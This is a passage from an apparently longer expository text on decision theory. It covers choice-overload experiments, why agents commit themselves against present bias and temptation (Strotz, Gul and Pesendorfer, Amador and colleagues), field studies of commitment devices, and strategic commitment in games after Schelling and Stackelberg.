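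In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, while those with 6 rated theirs 6.3. When offered a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, 48% of those who had chosen from 6 took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

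Ten years later, Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled all the randomised experiments they could find, published or not. The 50 experiments included 63 comparisons and 5,036 participants. The small selections averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The researchers measured the difference in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that people did worse with the larger selection. The average difference was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. An attempt to repeat the jam experiment in a German supermarket, with 504 shoppers, also gave 0.02, compared with 0.77 in Iyengar and Lepper's original.

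An average of zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that it helps in some cases and hurts in others. The results varied more than chance would explain, though much of the variation came from a few experiments with very large effects in either direction. People who knew the products or already had clear preferences tended to do better with more options. Researchers often chose unfamiliar products to avoid this, so their subjects were probably easier to overwhelm than most shoppers. Published experiments also showed more overload than unpublished ones.

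Some individual experiments fit the idea that overload comes from the effort of comparing options. With pencils described by one attribute, a larger selection slightly raised satisfaction (an effect of −0.12, where positive values indicate overload), but with six attributes it lowered satisfaction considerably (0.81). A large selection of chocolates had an effect of 1.21 on people under time pressure, compared with 0.08 on people who could take their time, although each group had only 21 people.

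Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, disagreed with the finding of no overall effect. They sorted the relevant conditions into four groups: how hard the task is, how complex the selection is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they mean to buy or only to browse. Once they took these into account, the overall effect of larger selections was significant. This is compatible with an average of zero in the earlier data, since harm under some conditions can cancel out benefits under others. We can therefore learn little about any particular choice from a single average.

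Later work hasn't settled the question. Zhang and Xu say that researchers widely regard the findings as inconsistent, even when pooled, and Misuraca (2024) reviews many conditions that make choice overload more or less likely. UCLA Anderson Review reports that a large field experiment with Alibaba's online shoppers also found circumstances where extra choice backfired.

Most of these experiments measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were, not whether they chose worse options. A shopper who leaves without jam still has her money, and may have decided that the jam wasn't worth the price. Scheibehenne and colleagues add that putting off a choice can be sensible, because a large selection suggests that good options will still be available later.

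Lower satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because the optimizer's curse would produce it even if nobody chose a worse chocolate. Suppose all the chocolates are equally good, and people judge them by eye with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the best-looking of 6 will seem about 1.3 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of 30 about 2.0. People who choose from 30 would be more disappointed with a chocolate that was just as good. If their goal was to enjoy it, they did do worse, but because they expected too much, and better information about the chocolates would have helped as much as a smaller box.

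There is also some evidence, though less, that people choose worse when they have more options. Iyengar and Lepper found that people wrote poorer essays when they had more topics to choose from. In other experiments, people made less informed decisions when they had more information to take in, and the number of attributes the options had mattered more than the number of options. In 2004, Iyengar and two colleagues found that employees were less likely to join a company pension plan if it offered more funds. Not joining is more likely to be a costly mistake than not buying jam, but the finding is a correlation across companies, which may have differed in other ways.

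### Schmidt's case for more choice

In *Do we have too much choice?*, the philosopher Schmidt (2025) argues that expanding people's options should remain an important goal for rich societies far beyond the level that well-off people in rich liberal countries have now. He argues against what he calls the Sufficiency View, which holds that these societies should expand choice only up to about that level.

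He accepts that more choice is sometimes worse, as in Gerald Dworkin's cases, but argues that someone who wants to limit choice in general needs evidence of harm that is large and consistent across many kinds of choice. The overload experiments don't provide it, because they mostly concern small purchases and their results are too mixed to show harm that outweighs the benefits of choice over a lifetime. His argument seems right, although he takes his list of conditions from Chernev and colleagues, who found a significant overall effect. That finding supports him less than the earlier average effect of zero.

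Schmidt also objects that most of the experiments look only at the short term. The psychologist Barry Schwartz complained that a huge selection had turned buying a pair of jeans into a day's work. Schmidt replies that someone who finds a slightly better style can go on buying it for years. As in Tom's calculation, the effort of choosing comes once and the gain recurs. But Schmidt is assuming that people can tell which option is better. People soon notice a bad pair of jeans, whereas someone who picks a bad pension fund may not find out for thirty years, while the loss grows.

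Schmidt's positive evidence is weaker. He cites a study of 56 countries in which people were happier where they felt they had more free choice and control over their lives. Feeling in control isn't the same as having many options, and Schmidt notes that it goes along with democracy and social tolerance, either of which might explain the result. Happy people may also be more likely to say they are in control. *Overchoice and motivation* (2023) cites a more relevant 2022 study, in which Reutskaja and colleagues found that feeling one has too little choice predicts dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling one has too much.

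Schmidt also argues from history. He thinks a northern European in 1982 would have been wrong to believe that people already had enough choice. Since then, incomes have risen, social norms have loosened, and people can live and work across the European Union. But a defender of the Sufficiency View can welcome each of these changes for the particular things it made possible, as Schmidt acknowledges in the case of a new medicine. The comparison with 1982 doesn't separate the benefit of having more options from the benefit of having those particular options.

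When large selections cause trouble, Schmidt would rather organise them better than shrink them. Amazon sells around 75 million products in the United States, and he says that if they were unsorted, customers would have much less freedom of choice, because they couldn't find anything. Organising options better is sound practical advice, and it agrees with Priya's shortlist, but his argument defends more freedom too easily. If options that are hard to find count as less freedom, then the difficulty of searching can never show that more freedom does harm, just as costs could never count against "cost-free" power.

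He is more convincing when he says that a harmful option is a reason to remove that option, not to reduce choice in general. Money lets people buy cigarettes, but nobody proposes to cut everyone's income for that reason. Similarly, someone who knows that B is worth 8 can remove B and keep the other options. When nobody knows which options are bad, a good default can limit the damage without removing anything. For example, an employer can automatically enrol its staff in a pension plan and let them switch funds or leave, so employees who never read the list of funds still get a pension.

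## Why would an agent restrict its own later choices?

Employees who join a pension plan by default can still leave it and spend the money. Some people would rather not have that freedom, even though they know which option is best for them, because they expect to want something else later. A *commitment* is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices and cannot easily undo. People make some commitments to influence others, but some would make sense even if no one else were around.

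In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), a paper about saving and spending, opens with these instructions. Strotz argued that someone who makes the best plan they can by today's wishes generally won't carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens.

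### Wanting one thing now and another later

Suppose an agent values an immediate payoff in full and any later payoff at half, however long the wait. At time 1, the agent can either take a payoff of 6 or wait and get 10 at time 2.

| When the agent compares them | Value of 6 at time 1 | Value of 10 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Time 1 | 6 | 5 |

At time 0, the agent prefers to wait for the 10. At time 1, the 6 is available immediately and counts in full, so the agent takes it. A set containing both payoffs is therefore worth only 3 at time 0, because that is the time-0 value of the 6 the agent will choose. Removing the 6 raises the set's value to 5.

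The agent has learned nothing new and hasn't miscalculated. It is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that its ranking of the same two outcomes changes merely because time has passed. It has a *present bias*, an extra weight on whatever it can have at once. Economists often write the value of a stream of payoffs $u_t, u_{t+1}, \dots$ to such an agent as

$$u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots),$$

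where $\delta$ is ordinary impatience and $\beta$ is less than 1 if the agent has a present bias. Here $\beta$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 1.

Impatience alone would not give the agent a reason to restrict itself. Suppose it halved the value of a payoff for each step of delay. The two payoffs would be worth 3 and 2.5 at time 0, and 6 and 5 at time 1. The agent would prefer the 6 at both times, so its later choice would match its plan. Strotz proved that if the weight on a payoff depends only on how far away it is, an agent will reliably stick to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. An agent can also value particular dates without being inconsistent. Strotz's example is that he might value champagne more on his birthday than on another day.

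He described two ways of dealing with the conflict. An agent can commit itself, or it can choose the best plan that it will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. Suppose our agent can also take a payoff of 4 at time 0 and give up the later payoffs. If it doesn't foresee its own behaviour, it turns down the 4 because it expects to wait for the 10, which is worth 5 to it at time 0. It later takes the 6, which was worth only 3 to it at time 0. A consistent planner knows it would take the 6, so it takes the 4 immediately. An agent that can commit itself to waiting gets the 10.

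So self-knowledge is worth something without a commitment, but in this case it makes the agent give up sooner. The consistent planner would pay up to 1 at time 0 to have the 6 removed. (A resolute agent, which sticks to its first plan, would wait for the 10 without needing a commitment.)

Strotz thought that people pay for commitments fairly often. They used Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and he himself chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He was puzzled that people don't do this more. He explained it by their uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, which leads them to pay to keep options open as well.

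### Options that are costly to refuse

Ulysses expected to give in. Someone who expects to hold out may still want to avoid the temptation, because holding out is unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled an agent that chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. Each meal $x$ has a value $u(x)$ when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation value $v(x)$. The value of a menu $A$ is

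$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

At lunchtime the agent picks the meal with the highest $u + v$. The menu is then worth the $u$ of that meal, minus the amount by which its $v$ falls short of the most tempting meal's. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this shortfall as the cost of self-control. Dean gives these numbers for the dieter who would rather not see a burger on the menu:

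| Meal | $u$ | $v$ | $u + v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A menu with only salad is worth 4 to a dieter. If the restaurant adds fish, the dieter still orders salad, but having to resist the fish lowers the menu's value to 3. If it adds a burger instead, the dieter orders the burger and the menu is worth 1. Adding fish to the menu with salad and a burger would not change its value, because only the most tempting meal counts as a temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that many mild temptations might be harder to resist than any one of them, but they leave this out to stay close to the standard theory.

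Their model replaces monotonicity with an axiom called set betweenness. If menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, then the two combined are no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. Adding options can therefore make a menu worse. The axiom also rules out the preference of the diner in Kreps's work, who likes a menu with steak and fish better than either dish alone because they don't know which they will want.

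Strotz's agent wants different things at different times, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has the same preferences throughout, including a preference for not having to struggle. Having the fish available therefore violates the no-cost condition but not the stable-goals condition. The two models also differ on when a restriction has helped. In Strotz's model, we can say without qualification that the agent is better off only if all its successive selves are, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's the dieter is simply better off without the fish.

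It is hard to tell from someone's choice of menus which model fits. Dean points out that a person who values salad alone at 4 and fish alone at 2 might value a menu with both at 3 for either of two reasons. They might choose the salad, but the effort of resisting the fish takes away 1, which gives 4 − 1 = 3. Or they might give in half the time without a struggle, which gives an average of (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

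To separate these reasons, an experimenter has to see what people do when they face a temptation they asked to avoid. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tempted people to read a story during a tedious task. She asked them whether they wanted access to the story, then used a random draw to decide whether they got it, so some people who had asked not to have it had to resist it. She classified a quarter to a third of her subjects as wanting the restriction because of the effort of self-control.

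### Commitment when useful news is on the way

If temptation were the only problem, an agent should remove every option but one. But if the agent also expects to learn something useful, doing this would keep it from acting on what it learns. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out how an agent that expects both temptation and new information should restrict itself.

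Suppose Leila has £900 to cover this month and next. On the first of the month she can make a binding rule about how she will spend it, but she doesn't yet know how much she will need. Let $c$ be what she spends this month, $k$ what she leaves for next month, and $\theta$ her need for money this month. On the first, she wants to maximise the average value of

$$\theta\, U(c) + W(k).$$

When Leila spends the money, she will know $\theta$, but she will maximise $\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$ instead, with $\beta$ below 1. If a bank could check her need, it could write a contract that gave her the right amount in every case. But only she knows her need, and when tempted she would exaggerate it.

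For example, suppose $U$ and $W$ are both the natural logarithm, $\beta$ is 0.8, and her need is equally likely to be any value from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Need | Spending she would choose in advance | Spending if free | Spending if she must save £400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £300 | £346 | £346 |
| 1 | £450 | £500 | £500 |
| 1.25 | £500 | £549 | £500 |
| 1.5 | £540 | £587 | £500 |

If left free, Leila would spend too much by her earlier standards, whatever her need turned out to be. If her need were above 1.2, she would spend more than £540, which she would not have approved in advance even for the greatest possible need. When she makes the rule, she has no use for the freedom to spend more than £540, so she should cap her spending at that amount or less.

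She should set the cap lower still. A cap of £540 affects her only if her need is between 1.2 and 1.5. The average need in that range is 1.35, for which she would choose in advance to spend about £517, so lowering the cap helps on average. A lower cap also affects her at smaller needs, which reduces the average need among the cases where it applies. She should stop at £500. That cap affects her when her need is above 1, and the average need is then 1.25, for which she would choose in advance to spend exactly £500. Capping her spending at £500 is the same as requiring her to save at least £400.

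Judged from the first of the month, this rule is worth about £2.20 more to her than complete freedom and £6.60 more than fixing her spending at £450. Because her temptation is mild, complete freedom would be better for her than no choice at all. If her temptation were stronger, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the best rule would make her save at least £450, and she would save exactly that amount whatever her need. Amador and colleagues prove in general that a stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum.

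They also claim that the best rule always includes some minimum, as long as the need has an upper limit. At the top of Leila's range, the later self wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve for any need, so flexibility has no benefit there. But Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showed that the best rule can also make people lose some of their money when they claim the greatest need, like a bank's penalty for early withdrawal. Their earlier paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), explains that Amador and colleagues had implicitly assumed that people withdraw something in every period, whatever their need. If the best contract leaves people nothing to withdraw in some period, it can include a penalty. So the claim about minimum savings holds without penalties only when this assumption is true.

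A minimum may not be enough even without penalties. Leila could also forbid herself to spend any amount between £400 and £450. She would then spend £400 when she would otherwise have spent slightly more, which her earlier self would welcome, but £450 when she would otherwise have spent slightly less, which is worse. This ban is worthwhile only if the lower needs in this range are much more common than the higher ones.

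Amador and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let $F(\theta)$ be the probability that the need is no greater than $\theta$, and let $f$ be the density. A minimum-savings rule is the whole solution if and only if

$$G(\theta) = F(\theta) + (1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

never decreases as $\theta$ rises to the level at which the minimum takes effect. If the density is smooth, this means that it can't fall by more than about $(2-\beta)/(1-\beta)$ per cent for each 1% rise in need. At $\beta = 0.8$ the limit is 6%. Leila's needs are all equally likely, so her density doesn't fall at all, and she can't improve on the simple rule. As $\beta$ gets closer to 1, nearly every pattern of needs meets the condition.

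### Do people want commitments, and do they help?

Leila could follow her rule by putting £400 on payday into an account that stays locked until next month. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested such an account with a bank in the Philippines, which offered it to 710 randomly chosen current and former clients. Those who opened one set a date or a savings goal and could not withdraw the money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, so an agent with stable goals would have had no reason to prefer it to an ordinary account.

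Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened the account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive an offer than among the control group. The comparison includes people who turned the account down, so keen savers choosing to sign up can't explain the difference. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested a present bias were more likely to accept.

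In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan offered data-entry workers in India a contract that could pay less than their usual one for the same work, but never more. Workers who chose it set a daily target and earned the usual piece rate if they met it, but only half that rate if they missed it. Over a year-long experiment, workers chose this contract about a third of the time, and offering it raised output by about 2%. Workers also did more as payday approached, as we would expect if they gave less weight to pay that was further off. The contract had the largest effect on the workers whose output rose most as payday approached.

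These results fit Strotz's account well, but such commitments are not especially common outside experiments. Dean (2017), in *Temptation and Self Control*, says there is "arguably not much" field evidence that people want them, apart from informal ones such as New Year's resolutions. That could be because few people are tempted, because they don't realise they will be, or because they value flexibility more than commitment.

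People may also choose the wrong commitment. Dean's later lecture notes describe a dieter who underestimates how tempting a burger will be and signs a contract to pay $2 for eating one. The penalty is too small to deter the dieter, who eats the burger anyway and ends up $2 worse off than without the contract.

Anett John found something similar in *When Commitment Fails* (2020), another experiment in the Philippines. She offered people a savings account that required regular deposits, with a penalty they set themselves for falling behind. About 27% accepted. The offer substantially raised average savings at the bank, but 55% of those who took the account fell behind and paid the penalty. John's evidence suggests they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. Most of the people who made the commitment were therefore probably worse off, even though average savings rose.

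*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an even more awkward finding from a study of 1,248 gym members. Members could choose to receive $80 unconditionally or only if they visited the gym a certain number of times in the next four weeks. Many chose the conditional payment, and it made them exercise more. But the researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid only if members stayed below a certain number of visits. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often.

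It is hard to think of a self-control problem that both contracts would solve, so some members must have been confused, careless or eager to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Taking a contract had little to do with how present-biased members were, or thought they were. If members took contracts because they knew they were inconsistent, making them more aware of it should have raised demand, but demand fell when the researchers gave them information that did this. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off on average, even though they exercised more.

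People can also restrict themselves too much. *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2019) reports an experiment in which a significant share of people wanted more commitment than they needed, judging by how much they lost when they faced the temptation, even after allowing for the unpleasantness of being tempted. This seems to have happened mainly because they expected to perform worse than they did. Le Yaouanq (2015), by contrast, found many people who overlooked commitments that would have helped them.

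In all this work, it is hard to find out what people expect of themselves. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, observe that people's forecasts of their own behaviour don't seem to predict whether they want a commitment. Coutts and Toussaert suspect the usual question is too crude because it asks for a single prediction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance they will do the amount of work they planned and a 60% chance they will do less, with that 60% spread over several smaller amounts. If asked for the most likely amount, they will name the one they planned. If they then do less, they will look naive, even though they thought they would probably fall short.

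Coutts and Toussaert designed an experiment for 1,000 people in Britain to test whether uncertainty explains the earlier findings. Participants decide how much of a dull task to do in a week's time and give a probability for each of ten possible amounts. They can then pay a penny for each amount they want to remove from next week's menu, or for each amount they want to add to an empty menu. A week later, they choose again. The published plan includes only a pilot with 58 people, which is far too small to answer the question. In *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) plan to use a food-ordering platform to ask people about the same meals by three methods. They will check whether people's preferences stay the same, since someone whose answers vary may remove a meal from the menu by mistake.

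### Whose goals should count?

Removing the 6 raised the value of our agent's option set from 3 to 5 as measured by its goals at time 0, but lowered it from 6 to 5 as measured by its goals at time 1. Both calculations are correct, so whether the restriction helped the agent depends on which goals we use.

The usual argument for siding with the earlier self is that it can compare the two options more fairly, because neither is available yet. Strotz thought that someone in 1955 was probably as good a judge as anyone else of how to divide money between himself in 1960 and himself in 1970. Leaving uncertainty aside, he would therefore let people bind themselves if the arrangement began a couple of years later. He was more worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure and harm later, such as selling oneself into bondage for something one wants now, which also involves an earlier self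 binding a later one. On this argument, the earlier self should prevail only when it is far enough from both options to be impartial.

The argument for letting the later self decide is that it has to live with the decision, and that choosing first gives the earlier self little authority. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the family's income, and each year he dies and the next brother takes over. Each brother cares about the others but weighs their interests differently. The brother in charge might set up a trust that his successors can't change, but it would be odd to say that the trust serves the whole family just because he wanted it. Strotz concludes that the ethical questions "remain basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

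A present bias may not be a defect, because it can come from caring about the future in a way that sounds reasonable. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that a properly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being in every future period, not only the pleasure they will have then. They show that such a person must be time-inconsistent. Suppose you give tomorrow's well-being a weight of 1/2 and the next day's a weight of 1/4, and there are no days after that. Tomorrow's well-being will include half of the next day's pleasure, so today you give the next day's pleasure a total weight of 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the same as tomorrow's pleasure. Tomorrow, though, you will give that day's pleasure a weight of 1 and the next day's only 1/2. The agent that took the 6 shows the same pattern.

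Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the question of whether an agent's earlier or later preferences should count, since their agent has a single set of preferences and temptation only makes it worse off. That seems right for a dieter who is tempted by a burger and wishes it weren't there. It is less convincing for someone who decides at lunch that the diet was a mistake.

Learning something useful can give the later self a better claim to decide. If Leila's boiler breaks on the tenth, she needs more money for a reason she would have accepted on the first. Amador and colleagues count this need as part of her goals, but treat the extra weight she gives to spending now as something to correct. An outsider who sees her spend £500 can't tell how much of it was for the boiler.

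The same question arises for Ines. At breakfast she wanted to reach the summit, but by noon she preferred to stay by the stove in the hut. The hut made her fail only if we judge her by the goal she had at breakfast, since it helped her achieve the one she had by noon.

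## How can giving up an option change what others do?

Some commitments work only if someone else knows about them, unlike Leila's savings rule, which only has to stop her from spending too much. Independence fails when losing an option changes how other people behave, and then even an agent that is never tempted can gain from the loss.

Suppose two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks Up or Down, and Column picks Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

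| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets one more point from Down than from Up. Column can work this out, so it expects Down and picks Right, and each gets 1 point. Down and Right is the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

Now suppose Row loses Down, and Column sees this happen. Row can only play Up, so Column's best reply is Left, and they get 2 each. If Column had kept playing Right, Row's payoff would have fallen from 1 to 0. Because Column switches to Left, it rises from 1 to 2 instead. Monotonicity doesn't apply, because Column's behaviour has changed.

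Row can't get the same result by promising to play Up. If Column believed the promise and picked Left, Row would do best to break it and take 3, so Column has no reason to believe it. But Row doesn't have to lose Down altogether. If Row had to pay a fine of 1.5 points for playing Down, Up would be better whatever Column did. Column would pick Left, Row would play Up, and nobody would ever collect the fine. (Only Row needs a restriction here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players do.)

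### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had this idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the book that founded game theory. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, applied it to cases where two sides would both prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about the terms. Each side would concede if it had to, and the other side knows this. He argued that a negotiator can win by giving up the ability to concede, since in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

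In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price and keeps his $5,000.

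Few people buy houses this way, but Schelling thought similar tactics were common. Before wage talks, union officials may persuade their members that the company can afford $2 an hour and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with less. The officials might then lose their jobs if they settled for $1.60, and the managers can see that. A government can negotiate under a law that its legislature won't have time to change. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether people in these positions are using the tactic deliberately.

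In these examples, the agent binds itself to get more at the other side's expense. An agent may also need to bind itself before anyone will deal with it at all. Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal rights of a corporation, and he explains that this right is "the power to make a promise".

Suppose a firm can turn a loan of 100 into 150, and it offers to pay back 110. If the lender can't sue, the firm does best by keeping all 150. The lender foresees this and doesn't lend, so the firm gets nothing. If the lender can sue, the firm will pay, which leaves it with 40 and gives the lender a profit of 10. The firm would like to be free not to pay once it has the money, but nobody will lend to it while it has that freedom.

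Schelling also imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but can't trust him not to inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to stay silent, but no court would enforce the promise. Because the prisoner would still be free to go to the police, the kidnapper may kill him. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

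### Choosing an output first

Two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the first firm earns

$$q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2),$$

which is highest when $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$. The same rule applies to its rival. If they choose at the same time, each therefore produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Suppose the first firm can bind itself to an output before its rival chooses. It knows the rival will respond by producing $(12 - q_1)/2$, making the price $(12 - q_1)/2$ as well. Its profit is then $q_1(12 - q_1)/2$, which is highest at an output of 6. The rival produces 3, the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the rival earns 9. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit this result to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published it in 1934.

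To earn its 18, the first firm has to give up the option of cutting its output later. Once the rival has produced 3, the first firm would prefer to cut its own output to 4.5, which would raise its profit to 20.25. But if it were still free to do so, the rival would expect the cut and produce more than 3, and both firms would end up back at 4 each.

Row's commitment helped both Row and Column, but here the rival loses 7, which is more than the first firm gains. Being able to see what the first firm has done also hurts the rival, which would earn 16 if everyone knew that it couldn't see. Ines's thermometer couldn't hurt her because the weather doesn't depend on whether she is looking. The first firm, however, produces 6 only because it knows its rival is watching.

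### What a commitment needs

A commitment can change what others do only if they see it, it is hard to undo, and it is made before they act. If any of these conditions is missing, Row can end up worse off than without a commitment.

| Row's attempt | Column picks | Row gets |
|---|---|---|
| Row loses Down, but Column doesn't know | Right | 0 |
| Row loses Down after Column has chosen | Right | 0 |
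| Row gives up Down but can take it back | Right | 1 |

The seller may be able to undo the house buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so he has reason to accept. To prevent this, Schelling suggests that the buyer bet with so many people that the seller couldn't afford to track them all down. The buyer must also act before the seller makes a similar bet never to sell for less than $19,000.

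### Does a small chance of error destroy the advantage?

Suppose Row can either bind itself to Up or keep the option of playing Down, and Column gets a report of which it did. If the report is always right, Row binds itself and gets a payoff of 2. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of error eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the report is right 99% of the time, and Row is certain to bind itself. Column then knows that any report that Row is not bound must be mistaken, so it picks Left whatever the report says. But then Row would do better to keep Down and get 3. So there is no equilibrium in which Row is certain to bind itself.

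If Row is certain not to bind itself, Column will treat any report that Row has done so as a mistake and pick Right. Row would then gain nothing by binding itself, so it is an equilibrium for Row not to bind itself and Column to pick Right. Each player gets a payoff of 1. The same argument works even if the report is right 99.99% of the time.

The argument leaves out the possibility that the players randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which they do, and that it gets close to full commitment as the errors become rarer. In the game between Row and Column, if the report is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, Row binds itself with probability

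$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Column always picks Left after a report that Row has bound itself. After a report that Row hasn't, Column picks Left with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$. With a 1% error rate, Row binds itself 98% of the time, Column picks Left after 49% of the reports that Row hasn't, and Row gets about 1.99 on average. Column can no longer dismiss every such report, because Row occasionally keeps Down. One in three of these reports is false, which makes Left and Right equally good replies for Column.

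In a third equilibrium, Row hardly ever binds itself and gets little more than 1. So whether noise destroys the advantage depends on which equilibrium the players end up in. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of how rational players choose between equilibria, and it selects the one close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations that gradually adopt whatever has been working. Their game is the same as this one, except that Column gets 1 instead of 2 for Up and Left. In most of their models the players could settle on the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases they always did. A player who departs from that outcome does worse, but in equilibria where players randomise, they are indifferent between their choices and so have less reason to return if they drift away.

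Real people seem to keep the advantage. Huck and Müller had economics students in Berlin play a similar game for money, with a new partner each round. The table shows how many first movers chose to commit.

| Accuracy of the report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

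Bagwell's argument predicts that nobody will commit in the last three rows. This was roughly right for beginners when the report was only 90% accurate, but not for players with some experience. (Huck and Müller suspect that the group with perfect reports got bored.) Second players acted as if a noisy report of commitment were false in only 16 of 212 cases. First players learned that their partners believed the reports, which made committing worthwhile. The groups were small, and there were too few bad reports to show whether players responded to them as van Damme and Hurkens would predict.

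Commitment can also fail because the other side may not bother to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity competition, a small cost of looking removes the whole advantage. If the price is 12 minus total output, the first firm has a single best output for any probability it assigns to its rival looking. The rival can work out that output, so it won't pay to check. The first firm then gains nothing by moving first. Both firms produce 4, and the rival earns 16 instead of the 9 it would earn if looking were free.

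Row has an easier time because it can be indifferent between its two choices. If looking lowers Column's payoff by 0.02, there is an equilibrium in which Row binds itself 98% of the time, Column looks half the time and picks Left whenever it doesn't look, and Row still gets 2. The value of commitment depends a good deal on how players observe one another. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in a contest where the second player can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

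All these difficulties arise because Row might secretly have kept Down. If a well-known law stopped anyone in Row's position from playing Down, Column wouldn't need a report, and Row would get its 2.

### When two commitments collide

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, each hoping that the other will swerve. Schelling observes that if one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other realises it, the other has to give way. But if both drivers do this, they crash.

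Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash costs each of them 10. If neither binds himself, each is equally likely to be the one who swerves, for an average of 0. Either driver can lock his steering wheel beforehand, but he can't see whether the other has done so until it is too late to change his mind. If the other driver has locked his with probability $p$, locking yours is worth

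$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 10 = 1 - 11p,$$

and leaving it unlocked is worth $-p$. You should therefore lock it only if $p$ is less than 10%.

In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each locks his wheel 10% of the time. They crash once in a hundred games, and each averages −0.1, which is worse than they would do if neither could lock his wheel.

Both firms can also bind themselves to an output of 6, each believing it is the first to do so. Total output is then 12 and the price is zero.

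Schelling imagines people who bargain by post and are bound by oath to their offers as soon as they sign the letter. If the letters cross, each side is bound to an offer the other can't accept. Schelling points out that this risk favours someone who is known to be out of reach, because news of the other side's commitment can't stop him from making his own. The same risk also gives both sides a reason not to commit at all. An agent that waits can also choose its best reply to what the other has done. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study players who weigh this advantage against the benefit of moving early.

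### Rules and discretion in government

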